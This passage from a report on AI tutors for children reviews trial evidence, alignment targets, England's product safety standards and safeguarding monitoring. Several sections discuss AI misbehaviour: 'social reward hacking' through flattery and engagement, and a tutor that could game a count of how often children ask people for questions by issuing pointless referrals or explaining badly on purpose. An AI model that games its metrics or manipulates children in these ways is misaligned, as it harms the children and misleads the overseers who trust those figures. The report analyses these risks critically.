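*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), is the broadest check on whether anyone has studied social development. It concludes that AI's effect on students' emotional and social development remains "largely unexamined" in studies with strong causal evidence. The review only includes papers collected up to October 2025, so it misses several of the larger trials, but those trials haven't filled the gap.

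| Trial | Comparison group | People working alongside the AI | Social or emotional measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | Usual maths lessons | Class teacher and a partner | Teachers' comments on pupils' enthusiasm |
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Usual remedial maths | Adult in charge of a small group | None |
| LearnLM, Britain | Pre-written hints or a human tutor | Tutor who checked each message | Helpfulness ratings from 27 pupils |
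| Tutor CoPilot, United States | Human tutors without AI | Tutor who wrote to the pupil | None among the main results |
| AI reading tutor, United States | The same AI, used alone | Staff or older pupils | None |

No result in the table shows whether children got on better with their teachers or classmates, felt they belonged at school, or became kinder. Enthusiasm and helpfulness are useful to measure, but a child can be enthusiastic about a tutor even if it leaves her spending less time with other people.

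Most trials also add an AI tutor to ordinary teaching, so they don't test replacement. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), for example, describes trials in English secondary schools where pupils used an AI tutor for four weeks to revise science they had already been taught, while their normal lessons continued. Such trials can show whether the tutor helps with revision, but not what happens when a school employs fewer science teachers.

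The next trials will probably leave much the same things unmeasured. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces trials in English secondary schools for 2027 that will test what pupils understand, remember and can apply. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, says that Google DeepMind plans to look more deeply at "relational intelligence", but doesn't explain how the company will measure it. One of the English trials will compare maths homework done with Gemini to the usual homework support. Researchers could easily ask those pupils who normally helps them with homework, and whether that person still does.

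Researchers could use existing measures. Teachers use the Student–Teacher Relationship Scale to rate their closeness and conflict with a child. Pupils use the Psychological Sense of School Membership scale to report whether they feel accepted and included at school. The Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire has five questions about prosocial behaviour, including whether a child shares readily with others.

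A teacher who dislikes AI may give harsher questionnaire ratings to children who use it. In a good trial, researchers would therefore also ask classmates whom they would go to for help, and observe what children do in games like those with stars and dice in the German mentoring trial. The researchers should also choose one main outcome in advance, to avoid chance findings like those that make the results of the first Big Brothers Big Sisters trial hard to interpret.

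### How many children a trial would need

A trial of social effects would have to be large, because the effects are probably small. By the earlier estimates, a child who spends 24 fewer hours a year with her maths teacher loses between 0.02 and 0.10 SD. It makes sense to start with the top of that range, which is the easiest to detect.

Suppose researchers assign *n* children to an AI tutor and *n* to ordinary teaching. Even if the tutor has no effect, the two groups' averages will differ a little by chance. The typical size of this chance difference, called the standard error, is √(2/*n*) SD. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces one that large only 5 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of getting a significant result, they need a true effect 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold,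 or 2.8 standard errors in total. For an effect of 0.1 SD, this means that 0.1 = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), and so

*n* = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 1,570 children in each group.

Assigning children to an AI tutor one by one would be a poor way to study displacement, and it is better to assign whole classes. If half of a class used an AI tutor and this gave the teacher more time, she might spend some of it with the other half. Both groups would then get more attention, and comparing them would not show the benefit.

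But classmates share a teacher and influence one another, so 25 children from one class provide less information than 25 children from different classes. If classmates' scores correlate at 0.05, the trial needs 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2 times as many children. That comes to about 3,450 children (138 classes) in each group, or about 6,900 children altogether.

A trial needs fewer children if it measures them beforehand, because earlier scores predict some of the differences in their final scores. Eedi Labs assumed that information such as an earlier maths test would explain half the variation in final scores, but still calculated only a 59 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD between its two AI groups of 375 pupils each. Children's social behaviour is probably harder to predict than their maths results, so measuring it beforehand would help less.

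Low use does the opposite. If only half the children use the tutor and the rest are unaffected, an effect of 0.1 SD on users averages out to 0.05 SD across the whole group. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many children, or nearly 14,000 in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.02 SD would take about 86,000 in each group, and it seems very unlikely that anyone would fund a trial that large.

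The existing trials are too small to offer much reassurance. The one in Sierra Leone had 24 classes in each group and could reliably detect an effect on maths only if it was about 0.3 SD or more. If it had also measured friendships and found no difference, AI tutoring could still have affected them by 0.1 SD in either direction.

### What the child would have had instead

How much human contact a child loses to an AI tutor depends on what she would have had without it. *Teaching with Gemini* notes that qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, particularly in the countryside. A child there who has no maths teacher can't lose lessons with one. A pupil also loses little or no contact if she is in an overcrowded class where the teacher gets to her once a week, or if her alternative is a pre-written hint.

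Suppose a girl's grandmother, a retired teacher, spends an hour with her every Sunday going over her maths and hearing about her week. If an AI tutor replaces those Sundays, the girl loses 36 hours with her grandmother over a school year. Because that time was one-to-one, the mentoring trials are a better guide to her loss than to the loss of time with a class teacher. Based on those trials, her loss would be roughly 0.03 to 0.16 SD if the AI makes up for none of it. She could be worse off overall even if the tutor improved her maths as much as Gemini did in Sierra Leone.

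No trial has tested a case like hers, and few people would want one that separated children from their grandmothers at random. Even the effect on learning of replacing a person with an AI is uncertain. LearnLM, with a human checking its messages, matched human tutors. But Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports a study in which AI teaching was less effective than one-to-one human tuition, though it was fast and largely accurate.

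Many people fear that poorer children will get AI tutors while richer children get human ones. The British government is planning AI tutoring for disadvantaged pupils, although researchers warn that the evidence is "lacking", according to Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reports that six companies will take part. The fear is plausible because human tutoring costs far more than AI tutoring, and well-off parents can pay for both. *One Click Away* puts Khanmigo at about $15 per pupil per year and intensive human tutoring at several thousand dollars.

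Most poor children don't have a human tutor for an AI tutor to displace. Suppose a school spends $15,000 a year on an AI tutor for 1,000 pupils. If human tutoring costs $3,000 per pupil, the same money would pay for only five of them to be tutored, and the other 995 would get nothing. So buying the software takes away very little human tutoring. But a school that leaves a teaching post empty because it has an AI tutor saves several times what the software costs, and every pupil that teacher would have taught has one fewer adult teaching them.

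AI tutors may also do least for the pupils they are supposed to help. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started one SD above average in maths gained about 0.45 SD from the Gemini lessons, while those one SD below gained only about 0.06 SD. In the American reading trials, the children who used the AI without a human tutor tended to be stronger pupils and were less likely to receive special education. Robinson and colleagues point out that adults may have had good reasons to excuse some children with special needs. Still, most of the children in those trials were poor, and nearly half of those given the AI tutor without a human one never used it. If schools like theirs replaced reading staff with an AI tutor, many children would get no help from either.

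## What should an AI tutor for children be aligned to?

Developers who rely on the trials so far will build tutors that raise marks. Whether that makes a good tutor depends on the alignment target, which developers set in several ways. During training, they reward some replies and penalise others, so the model produces more of the rewarded kind. They also write standing instructions that the model receives before a child's first message. Finally, they release whichever version of the tutor does best on what they measure. If a company puts kindness to children in the instructions but releases the version that keeps them online longest, its real target is time online.

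### What the child asks for

The simplest target is to give the child what she asks for. She knows things that no developer does, for example, that she understands the word "usually" but has trouble reading it. She will also stop using a tutor that ignores her.

But Maya will ask for the answers at nine in the evening, when she still has six equations left. The philosopher Robert Noggle points out in *Special Agents* that we regard children as persons but neither expect nor allow them to run their own lives. Adults tell them when to sleep and make them do their homework. A tutor that granted every request would give Maya more control over her schooling than her parents or teachers allow.

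The answers a child wants from an AI tutor tonight may conflict with what she wants to learn over the school year, and some children recognize this themselves. *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI* (Özkul and Vosloo, 2025) describes UNICEF's consultations with children aged 10 to 17 in seven countries. The children valued AI for explaining difficult topics, but some feared becoming dependent on it. A Brazilian teenager described getting a chatbot to write an assignment, then asked, "Did you learn to write?"

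A tutor can also change what a child wants. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) criticises alignment methods that treat people's preferences as fixed before they meet the AI. "Socioaffective alignment" means aligning an AI while accounting for how it and its user influence each other over time. If six months of instant answers make Maya less patient, she will ask for more instant answers, and a tutor aligned to her requests would seem to suit her better and better. The paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, but the argument probably applies more strongly to children, whose preferences are still forming.

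### Minutes and marks

A company could instead aim to increase the time children spend with its tutor. Children do have to use a tutor to learn from it, but Maya will also spend more time with it if it explains slowly, flatters her, or chats about her weekend. The tutor does better on this target the more of her evening it takes up, even if she used to spend that time with her family.

Kirk and colleagues call this kind of failure "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to get short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. They quote the chief executive of the companion app Replika asking how anyone could fail to love something "that is always there for you, that never criticises you". A tutor has to criticise, so a developer who designed one never to do so would make it worse at teaching.

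The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers have a conflict of interest when they optimise a system to keep customers or make money from them. He thinks this is wrong even if nobody gets hurt, and compares it to a trustee investing the trust's money in a business she profits from. She has broken her duty even if the investment does well, because the people who depend on her are entitled to a judgment free of that conflict. Lange is more lenient about satisfaction ratings, which he regards as an imperfect measure of users' interests. But a developer is disloyal if it knows the ratings are misleading and keeps using them because correcting them would reduce engagement. A child's thumbs-up for a finished worksheet could easily be a misleading measure of the child's interests.

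In Lange's view, a developer should remove the conflict if possible. Failing that, it should keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, and if it can't do that either, it should stop the activity. A tutoring company can partly remove the conflict by charging schools a fixed fee per pupil, although it will still want impressive usage figures when the contract is up for renewal.

Test gains are a better target than minutes of use. They usually benefit the child, outsiders can check them, and a tutor that gives away answers will do badly if the child takes the test without it. But if tutors are like the teachers Jackson studied, a tutor's effect on test scores is a poor guide to its other effects. A developer who looks only at maths scores won't notice when Maya stops asking her father about brackets.

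### Instructions from parents and schools

Parents and teachers could decide what the tutor aims at. They know the child and are responsible for her, and she can complain to them if she dislikes the result. Her teacher can, for example, tell the tutor to use the method the class has learned and to leave the hardest problem for tomorrow's lesson.

But these adults have interests of their own. A head teacher with a budget deficit may want software that keeps fifty children quiet, and a tired father may want the homework finished by eight. They may also disagree, as when the teacher forbids the tutor to give answers and the father tells it to give them.

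The company that supplies the tutor gives it instructions too. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that companies routinely add their own instructions, called a "system prompt", to what the user types. It argues that alignment research has neglected conflicts between users' aims and these companies' interests, and proposes borrowing the duty of loyalty from the law of agency. This duty requires an agent, such as someone selling your house, to put your interests above their own. It demands more than helpfulness, which is largely following directions well. The duty is harder to apply to a tutor that a school buys, a parent supervises and a child uses, because the tutor could be acting for any of them.

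Even well-meaning parents may want something that limits their child. In *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, Bandman (2001) discusses *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. He objects that this denied a 15-year-old girl a say in her own education. A tutor aligned only to parents' instructions would not support a girl in her position if she wanted to stay in school against her parents' wishes.

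### The child's best interests

International law has a standard for such conflicts. Under Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, "the best interests of the child shall be a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention. It binds governments, which must also ensure that private companies serving children consider those interests.

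The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 14* (2013) explains how to apply the article. "Primary" means that a child's interests get more weight than other considerations, although except in adoption they can still be outweighed. Whoever makes the decision judges which of the child's interests are relevant and how much weight each should have. The committee suggests considering the child's views, identity, family and other relationships, safety, vulnerability, health and education. A tutor with this target would have to consider both Maya's algebra and her conversations with her father. It would also have to give weight to her own wishes, but wouldn't always have to follow them.

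International bodies have started to apply the standard to AI. One of the ten requirements in UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* is to support children's best interests, development and well-being. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, calls for children's rights, including their best interests, to be at the core of any AI they may use.

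But almost anyone can claim to act in a child's best interests. The committee itself warns that governments have used the phrase to justify racist policies, and parents to defend their own interests in custody disputes. A tutoring company could also use it to describe whatever its product already does. *The evolving digital landscape and best interests of the child* (Özkul and Vosloo, 2026) finds that more and more digital policies include the principle, but that there is little guidance on putting it into practice.

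The law on guardians and trustees makes the standard somewhat firmer. A guardian must use a child's inheritance for the child and may not put it into her own business. Lawyers call people with duties like this fiduciaries. Lange argues that the developer of an AI assistant is in a similar position if it controls how the system behaves, users can't check this, and they come to rely on a product that presents itself as acting for them. He names tutoring assistants among the clearest cases. His argument covers users of all ages, and it is stronger for an eleven-year-old, who is unlikely to understand the terms of service.

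Lange also thinks a fiduciary has a duty to find out about harm. A child may not notice that she has gradually stopped asking people for help, but a company with records of thousands of children might. If the company could check for this and doesn't, Lange would say it has already failed in its duty of care. He concedes that this gives the company a reason to watch users more closely, which is a form of power over them.

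A duty of loyalty determines whose interests a developer must put first, but not what those interests are. A perfectly loyal developer might believe that Maya needs only higher maths scores. Lange also notes the objections that courts would struggle to enforce such duties for millions of users and that calling developers fiduciaries could prevent stronger regulation. He proposes these duties as an addition to regulation.

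In 1980, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a child has a "right to an open future". Only adults can exercise certain rights, such as choosing a religion, but others can violate those rights while the person is still a child. Similarly, a two-month-old can't walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her future right to do so. Feinberg's idea counts against a tutor that gives away answers, because a girl who never learns algebra can't choose at eighteen to study engineering. It also counts against a tutor that lets her lose the ability to learn from people, since she would then have fewer ways to learn.

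However, Joseph Millum argues in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014) that the right is less useful than it looks. If it protects every option, it is too demanding, because a child who spends hours on the violin can't spend those hours on gymnastics, for instance. If it protects only a reasonable range of options, we need some other way to decide which ones to include, and Feinberg doesn't provide it. Millum also thinks the example of the baby's legs is misleading, because she already has a right not to be injured, which cutting them off would violate.

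Millum's objection seems right. Feinberg's idea can rule out a tutor that leaves a child unable to think or choose for herself, since hardly anyone disputes that children should develop those capacities. But a developer can't use it to decide how much conversation a child should give up for a given gain in maths.

A developer therefore has to say which of a child's interests the tutor should serve. Learning is an obvious one, and relationships with people should be another. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021), on the digital world, says that devices should not be a substitute for in-person contact among children or between children and their parents, and that technology should not undermine in-person education. Kirk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from psychology, drawing on a well-tested theory that counts a sense of belonging among people's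 basic needs, alongside competence and autonomy. Jaksa (2026), in *AI Can Read to Our Children. That Doesn’t Mean It Should*, an opinion piece for Education Week, asks for AI tools that encourage children to interact with caregivers and teachers.

Relationships are worth naming even if they are already part of a child's best interests. The researchers who ran the large trials presumably cared about children's relationships too, but still left them out. Sleep and outdoor play are arguably worth naming as well, but relationships have a stronger claim because a tutor does work that people used to do, and the better it gets, the less reason a child has to ask those people for help.

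### A worked choice between two tutors

Suppose a school is choosing between two AI tutors. Over a year, tutor A raises maths scores by 0.20 SD but leads each child to ask people 10 fewer questions a week. Tutor B raises scores by 0.17 SD and doesn't reduce the number of questions children ask people. For an average child, the difference in scores is about one percentile point. If the school aims only to maximise learning, it will choose A.

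One way to include relationships is to subtract something for each question lost. If *w* is the value of one question a week, measured in SDs of maths, then

score = learning gain − *w* × questions lost per week.

Tutor A scores 0.20 − 10*w*, where *w* is the value in SD that the school places on each lost question, and tutor B scores 0.17. The two are equal when *w* = 0.003, so the school should choose B if *w* is higher than that.

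| Value of one question a week | Score of tutor A | Score of tutor B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 | A |
| 0.001 SD | 0.19 | 0.17 | A |
| 0.003 SD | 0.17 | 0.17 | Equal |
| 0.005 SD | 0.15 | 0.17 | B |

We can estimate *w* very roughly from the mentoring trials. If each question takes two minutes of an adult's attention, ten questions a week add up to 12 hours over a 36-week school year. By the earlier estimates, 12 hours with an adult is worth between 0.01 and 0.05 SD of social or moral development, so each weekly question is worth between 0.001 and 0.005 SD. The break-even value is in the middle of that range. So even if we treat an SD of kindness as equal to an SD of maths, which is a moral judgment, the school can't tell from current evidence which tutor is better.

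The school could set a limit instead of choosing a weight. It might reject any tutor that leads children to ask people fewer questions, then pick whichever remaining tutor teaches best. This rules out A and leaves B.

A limit also prevents a bad trade that a weight would allow. Suppose the school sets *w* at 0.005 SD, and a new tutor raises test scores by 0.40 SD but cuts the child's questions by 40 a week. The tutor's total is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, which beats B, even though 40 may be every question the child used to ask. The formula subtracts the same amount for each lost question, but losing the last one probably does far more harm than losing the first.

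But a strict limit would reject a tutor that raised scores by 0.40 SD and led children to ask one fewer question a week, a trade most parents would gladly accept. A better rule might allow a small loss, perhaps two questions a week, and use a weight to compare the tutors that stay within it. The school should also look beyond the average. If half the children ask ten more questions and the other half ask ten fewer, the average loss is zero, but a lonely boy may be among those who ask fewer.

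### How a tutor could game the count

Tutor A's developer could meet the no-loss limit without changing how the tutor teaches by having it stop ten times a week and send the child to ask her teacher something pointless, such as whether 12 is an even number. The number of questions she asks people would return to its old level, and the learning gain would stay at about 0.20 SD. Tutor A would then meet the limit and beat B at any weight.

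In a class of 25, the teacher would get 250 of these questions a week. At half a minute each, they would take up 125 minutes, half the time in her five 50-minute lessons. She would have less time for the quiet boy who needs her, and the children might learn that asking an adult is a chore.

Kirk and colleagues mention a standard example from AI safety, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up learns to knock over vases so that there is more mess to clean. A tutor trained to increase the number of questions children ask people could similarly learn, without anyone intending it, to explain brackets badly, because a confused child will go and ask her father. The figures would then show good progress in maths and plenty of family conversation, even though her father was doing the teaching.

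It would help to count only useful referrals, where the person can do something the tutor can't, such as look at the child's drawing, tell her what the class did on Tuesday, or comfort her. Researchers could also ask the child and the person she talked to whether the conversation was worth having. But a developer could game these measures too, by sending children only to adults who give high ratings. Developers would therefore do better to keep some measures out of training and use them only as checks. Lange wants people with no commercial tie to the developer to review what it monitors, which makes sense because a company has little reason to question a count that makes it look good.

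### Should a tutor teach morals?

If a tutor can affect children's moral development, a developer might want to build one to teach them right from wrong. Gorsky and Levin (2025) are optimistic about this in *Cognifying Education*. They suggest that an AI could examine one dilemma through several ethical theories, argue both sides of a historical dispute about war, or point out that a student put honesty first in one case but not in another and ask her what the difference was. A teacher with 25 pupils can seldom do this for each of them. The hope is reasonable, but Gorsky and Levin support it mainly with arguments and classroom anecdotes, and nobody has properly tested it.

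They also claim that a well-aligned AI lacks the pride and cultural partiality that people bring to moral discussion. The claim about pride is plausible, since a tutor has no reputation to defend. The claim about cultural partiality is doubtful, because someone has to choose the values the AI learns. Gorsky and Levin themselves describe how Anthropic trains its model Claude to follow written principles and once invited about 1,000 members of the public to propose some. That is a broader group than a company's staff, but most of them could still disagree with Maya's parents.

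Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship*, a post about university teaching, argues the opposite. Good teachers hold themselves to standards in front of their students and expect the students to do the same. An AI can demonstrate how to build an argument, the post says, but it can't be committed to arguing fairly, because it lacks the mental states that commitment requires. Its students therefore won't work as if it would be proud of them or disappointed. The post allows that an AI may be better for a student who is too embarrassed to raise a taboo idea with a teacher.

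Both sides may be right, because they are talking about different parts of morality. Gorsky and Levin mostly describe moral reasoning, while the post is about what makes someone live by a standard. Sam knew it was wrong to push Ali off the swing, and discussing Kant's ethics wouldn't have stopped him. A child could become very good at debating honesty with a tutor and still lie when nobody can check.

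A middle position would be for the tutor to behave well and explain its reasons, but leave contested questions to families and schools. It can't avoid morality entirely, because when it makes a mistake in Maya's algebra, it will either admit the mistake or bluff. If she asks it to write an essay for her to hand in as her own, it can refuse and explain that her teacher would be misled about what she needs help with, which is close to Hoffman's induction. If she asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, it can set out the main arguments, ask what she thinks, and suggest she discuss it with her family.

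The tutor should also be honest about itself. Lange thinks a system should express only commitments its developer can keep. A tutor that tells Maya "I'll always be here for you" makes a promise the company may break by discontinuing the product. When she solves a problem without a hint, the tutor can truthfully tell her so, and that may do her more good.

The hard part of this position is deciding which questions are contested. Some parents believe that girls need less schooling than boys, but a tutor shouldn't present that as an open question. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says that tradition can't justify denying children their rights under the convention, which gives developers a minimum to work from. Beyond that minimum, developers have good reason to keep a tutor from telling children what to think, because a tutor with ten million users could give all of them the same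 view. A mistake would then be much harder to correct than one made by a teacher who tells her class what to think about meat, since she reaches 25 children who will have other teachers with other opinions.

This restraint disadvantages children whose families never discuss such things. A teacher could still give them the wide discussion that Gorsky and Levin describe by using the AI to prepare arguments for a class debate, where the children would also have to listen to each other.

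### Teenagers, unsafe homes and lost learning

A sixteen-year-old might reasonably say that whom he talks to is none of a software company's business. The committee says adults should move from directing a child to reminding and advising him as he matures, and later to talking with him as an equal. UNICEF Innocenti's *Children’s Best Interests in Digital Policy and Practice* (2026) lists features that are "smarter, not stricter" among children's wishes for technology. A tutor that answered every chemistry question by suggesting a chat with his mother would be too strict and wouldn't help him learn chemistry.

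But a limit on lost human contact mainly restricts the developer. The tutor can answer the boy's question at once, mention his school's study group once, and let him turn off such suggestions. The company would still have to check that it isn't drawing teenagers as a group away from people. If they simply prefer the tutor, though, a limit that allows no loss of contact would count their free choice as a fault. Relaxing the limit with age seems sensible, but Kirk and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell a free choice from one that the product has shaped.

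Contact with particular adults is dangerous for some children. If a boy's father hits him for bad marks, a tutor could get him hurt by sending him to his father for help or by sending his father a list of his mistakes. The committee accepts that keeping families close can conflict with protecting a child from violence at home, and says decision-makers must then weigh the two. In its 2021 comment, the committee adds that privacy may be vital when parents are the threat, and objects to educational technology that documents a child's activity and shares it with parents without the child's knowledge or consent.

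A tutor usually can't tell which homes are unsafe, so its default behavior has to be safe for this boy. It could suggest "someone you trust" without naming his father, and tell him plainly what adults can see. If he reveals that he is in danger, it should direct him to a helpline or a responsible adult outside the home. School can be unsafe too, and a girl shouldn't have to ask classmates who bully her for help with fractions. The developer shouldn't count it as a loss when such children ask fewer questions of people who mistreat them. The German honesty results suggest that these are often the children who most need another adult, so the tutor should help them find one.

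The last objection is that children learn less. Pupils at a school that chooses B score 0.03 SD lower in maths than they would with A. If 1,000 otherwise average pupils took an exam with the pass mark set at the old average, about 12 more would pass with A. Those 12 are worse off with B, and a school that hides this isn't taking their interests seriously. Education is also on the committee's list, and the convention doesn't rank one right above another.

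A school could reasonably depart from the limit for a ten-year-old who still can't read, because reading affects everything else she does at school. It should write down why and review the decision after a term, since the committee prefers decisions that adults can revise as a child develops. Where children have no maths teacher to ask, tutor A might displace hardly any questions they would otherwise ask a person, so the school could choose it for the extra learning.

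## How can a tutor be built and tested so that it leads children back to people?

Before a company can build a tutor that supports children's relationships, it needs rules about what the tutor should do. The most detailed so far are the *Generative AI product safety standards*, which England's Department for Education updated on 19 January 2026. Under these standards, a tutor should not sound like a person, flatter pupils or try to befriend them. It should suggest that pupils ask classmates and teachers for help, end sessions that go on too long, and report to teachers on how pupils use the tutor.

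The Department for Education worked on an earlier version of the standards with technology companies including Google and Microsoft, according to its *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*. Its *Generative AI in Education* (2026) adds that more than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions before the update. The standards are guidance for companies that sell to schools, so they do little for a child who does her homework with ChatGPT at home. Davies, in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools in schools don't meet them yet. Developers often build on models that tend to flatter users and answer quickly, and they have to counter both tendencies.

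### The rules and the evidence for them

The rule against flattery has the best evidence. It forbids remarks such as "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!", and a related rule forbids unjustified confidence. In the randomised experiments on quarrels, adults became less willing to apologise when an AI took their side. Those experiments didn't involve children or schoolwork, but the rule limits a tutor very little, since it can still give honest praise.

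There is less evidence for the rules against personal relationships. To prevent emotional dependence, a tutor should not ask pupils about their feelings or use phrases that could isolate them, such as "No one else will understand". Surveys link emotional use of chatbots with loneliness, but this may be because lonely children use chatbots more. The trial of the companion app Replika found no overall effect on adults' relationships. Still, a maths tutor loses almost nothing by not asking about a pupil's weekend, so even weak evidence justifies this rule.

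It is harder to know what the tutor should do if Maya is the one who brings up her quarrel with Leila. The Department for Education expects replies to a distressed child to be "non-validating" and to direct the child to human help. A developer who applies this too strictly could build a tutor that changes the subject, as the toy Gabbo did when a three-year-old talked about feeling sad. A better reply would be "That sounds upsetting. Is there someone at home or school you could tell?", although a strict reader might call "That sounds upsetting" validating.

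Tutors should also avoid names, avatars and characters that suggest a person, except in short role-plays such as language practice. The reading tutor Amira, which has a woman's name, might need renaming. The rule is meant to limit children's attachment to the product, but removing the name may not be enough, since a good tutor's responsive guidance can also lead children to treat it as a person.

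Another rule, aimed at displacement, is that a tutor should remind pupils that AI can't replace human relationships. The department's example is "Consider asking a classmate or teacher about this". None of the large trials tested whether pupils act on such messages, and children will probably learn to skip a sentence that keeps appearing. Maya is more likely to go to her teacher if the message gives her a reason, such as that her teacher can show her the diagram from Tuesday's lesson.

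The standards also call for time limits, though they don't give a number of minutes. Once a pupil reaches the limit, the tutor stops until a teacher or administrator resets it. The main evidence for limits is that heavier users in the four-week ChatGPT trial were lonelier, but this doesn't show that chatting caused the loneliness. Pupils in the American reading trials who worked alone averaged only 2 to 5 minutes a week, far below any sensible limit. A limit may also backfire at home. If the tutor locks Maya out at 9 p.m. with two equations left, her teacher probably won't be there to reset it, but she can still use ChatGPT.

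Removing features that keep children online may be more useful. The standards forbid a tutor from changing how it responds when a child tries to leave. Education minister Paul Waugh has raised a similar concern about game-like features that increase screen time, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026).

Finally, teachers should get reports on how long each pupil uses the tutor, how personal the conversations become, and how much the pupil lets the tutor do thinking that the pupil was meant to practise (cognitive offloading), for example by pressing a button for the full solution. These reports could give a teacher back some of what she loses when Maya stops asking her about brackets. The best evidence for them is Holstein's experiment with glasses that showed teachers which pupils were stuck. But the glasses worked during the lesson, when the teacher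 could walk over and help, so a report she opens on Friday afternoon will probably help less.

None of these reports would show whether Maya still asks her father about equations. But the department expects developers to publish a plan for tracking how the product affects child development, including the outcomes they will measure. One outcome could be how many questions children ask people.

### Does it matter if a tutor says "I"?

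The most disputed rule is that a tutor should avoid statements such as "I think" and describe its function instead, as in "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". In the podcast *Should an AI tutor for kids say “I”?*, Hills and Henkel (2026), who both work on educational technology, question this rule. Owen Henkel helped build Rori, an AI maths tutor, so he has some stake in the answer.

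The rule assumes that the word "I" makes a chatbot seem human, and that a chatbot that seems human draws children into unhealthy relationships. If either assumption is false, banning the word won't protect children in the way the department hopes.

Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption about the word "I" with 1,530 American adults in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*. A simulated language model called itself either "I" or "The system", and replied either in text alone or in text and speech. According to Hills and Henkel's summary, the pronoun made no difference to how humanlike or trustworthy the chatbot seemed, but adding a voice made it seem more human. If half the participants saw each pronoun, the experiment could reliably detect an effect as small as 2.8 × √(2/765) = 0.14 SD, so the word probably didn't have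 a large effect on these adults.

The four-week ChatGPT trial bears on the other assumption. A more expressive, humanlike voice did not leave people with worse well-being than text did. Hills and Henkel conclude that well-being depended on how much people used the chatbot and how they perceived it. They are right about the voice, because the researchers assigned it at random. But participants chose how long to chat and formed their own opinions of the chatbot, so loneliness may have influenced both.

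An earlier experiment gives the department slightly more support. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested the same pronouns on 2,165 adults. Those who read "I" rated the information as more accurate and less risky, but only in one context. An isolated result like that could be due to chance. If it is real, the harm is that people trust wrong answers too much, which matters for a maths tutor even if no child becomes fond of it.

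All three studies used adults, and children may respond differently. Six- to nine-year-olds became more eager to learn from a robot after a few sentences about its "mind", so a tutor's description of itself could affect children more than adults. But children who grow up with chatbots may be unaffected when a tutor calls itself "I". In the 2026 experiment, the youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, were less inclined than older ones to see the system as human.

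A rule against the tutor saying "I" is probably harmless but not very useful, and a seven-year-old may find "this system generates suggestions" harder to follow than "I think". A greater danger is that a company removes the pronoun, keeps a warm voice and open-ended chat, and declares its tutor safe. Developers should worry more about tutors claiming to have feelings or to care, since those claims are false as well as possibly harmful.

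A company could easily settle this dispute by randomly assigning pupils to a tutor that says "I" or one that says "this system", with nothing else changed. After a term, researchers could ask the children whether the tutor has feelings and whom they would tell if they were upset. About 1,570 children in each group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The company could assign pupils individually rather than by class, because the wording a child sees has little effect on her classmates.

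### Monitoring children without losing their trust

The Department for Education also expects tutors to look for signs of distress, including mentions of self-harm, use at night, and phrases such as "no one will help". If a tutor finds a worrying pattern, it should notify the school's designated safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for protecting pupils from harm. This makes sense for a child in danger, because most young Americans who turn to chatbots when they feel bad tell nobody, and an alert may be the only way an adult finds out.

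But a child who knows that the tutor reports her may stop telling it anything, and one who finds out later may stop trusting the school. Researchers were debating this problem long before AI tutors. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, a review of research on young people and AI (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), notes that early work on online safety favoured parental controls and monitoring, but later researchers argued that restrictive approaches undermine young people's autonomy and trust.

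The English standards include a broad range of possible signs of concern, such as repeated greetings and reluctance to end a session, so a boy who says good morning to his tutor every day could appear in a report for safeguarding staff.

A tutor that flags messages broadly also raises many false alarms. Suppose that 10 pupils in a school of 1,000 write something in a term that shows they are in real danger. Saha and colleagues cite a test in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky conversations, so suppose that the tutor catches 7 of the 10. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990 pupils, it raises 20 false alarms, and about three-quarters of its alerts are wrong. That may be acceptable, since 27 alerts in a term take little work to check. But if it flags any sign of sadness, and so wrongly flags 10 percent of the other pupils, it raises 99 false alarms,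 and more than nine in ten alerts are wrong. Staff may then stop reading them carefully.

School counsellors deal with the same conflict by telling children at the start that they keep conversations private unless someone is in danger. A tutor could explain this in words a child understands, and send alerts only about danger. When it is safe, the tutor could tell the child before sending an alert and ask which adult she would like to talk to. Parts of the standards fit this approach. Under them, teachers' reports should describe how personal a child's conversations are without disclosing what she wrote, and the department points to a data-protection code under which companies should tell children clearly about monitoring. The arrangement would still reduce children's trust somewhat, but much less than if they discovered secret monitoring.

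### Designs that include people

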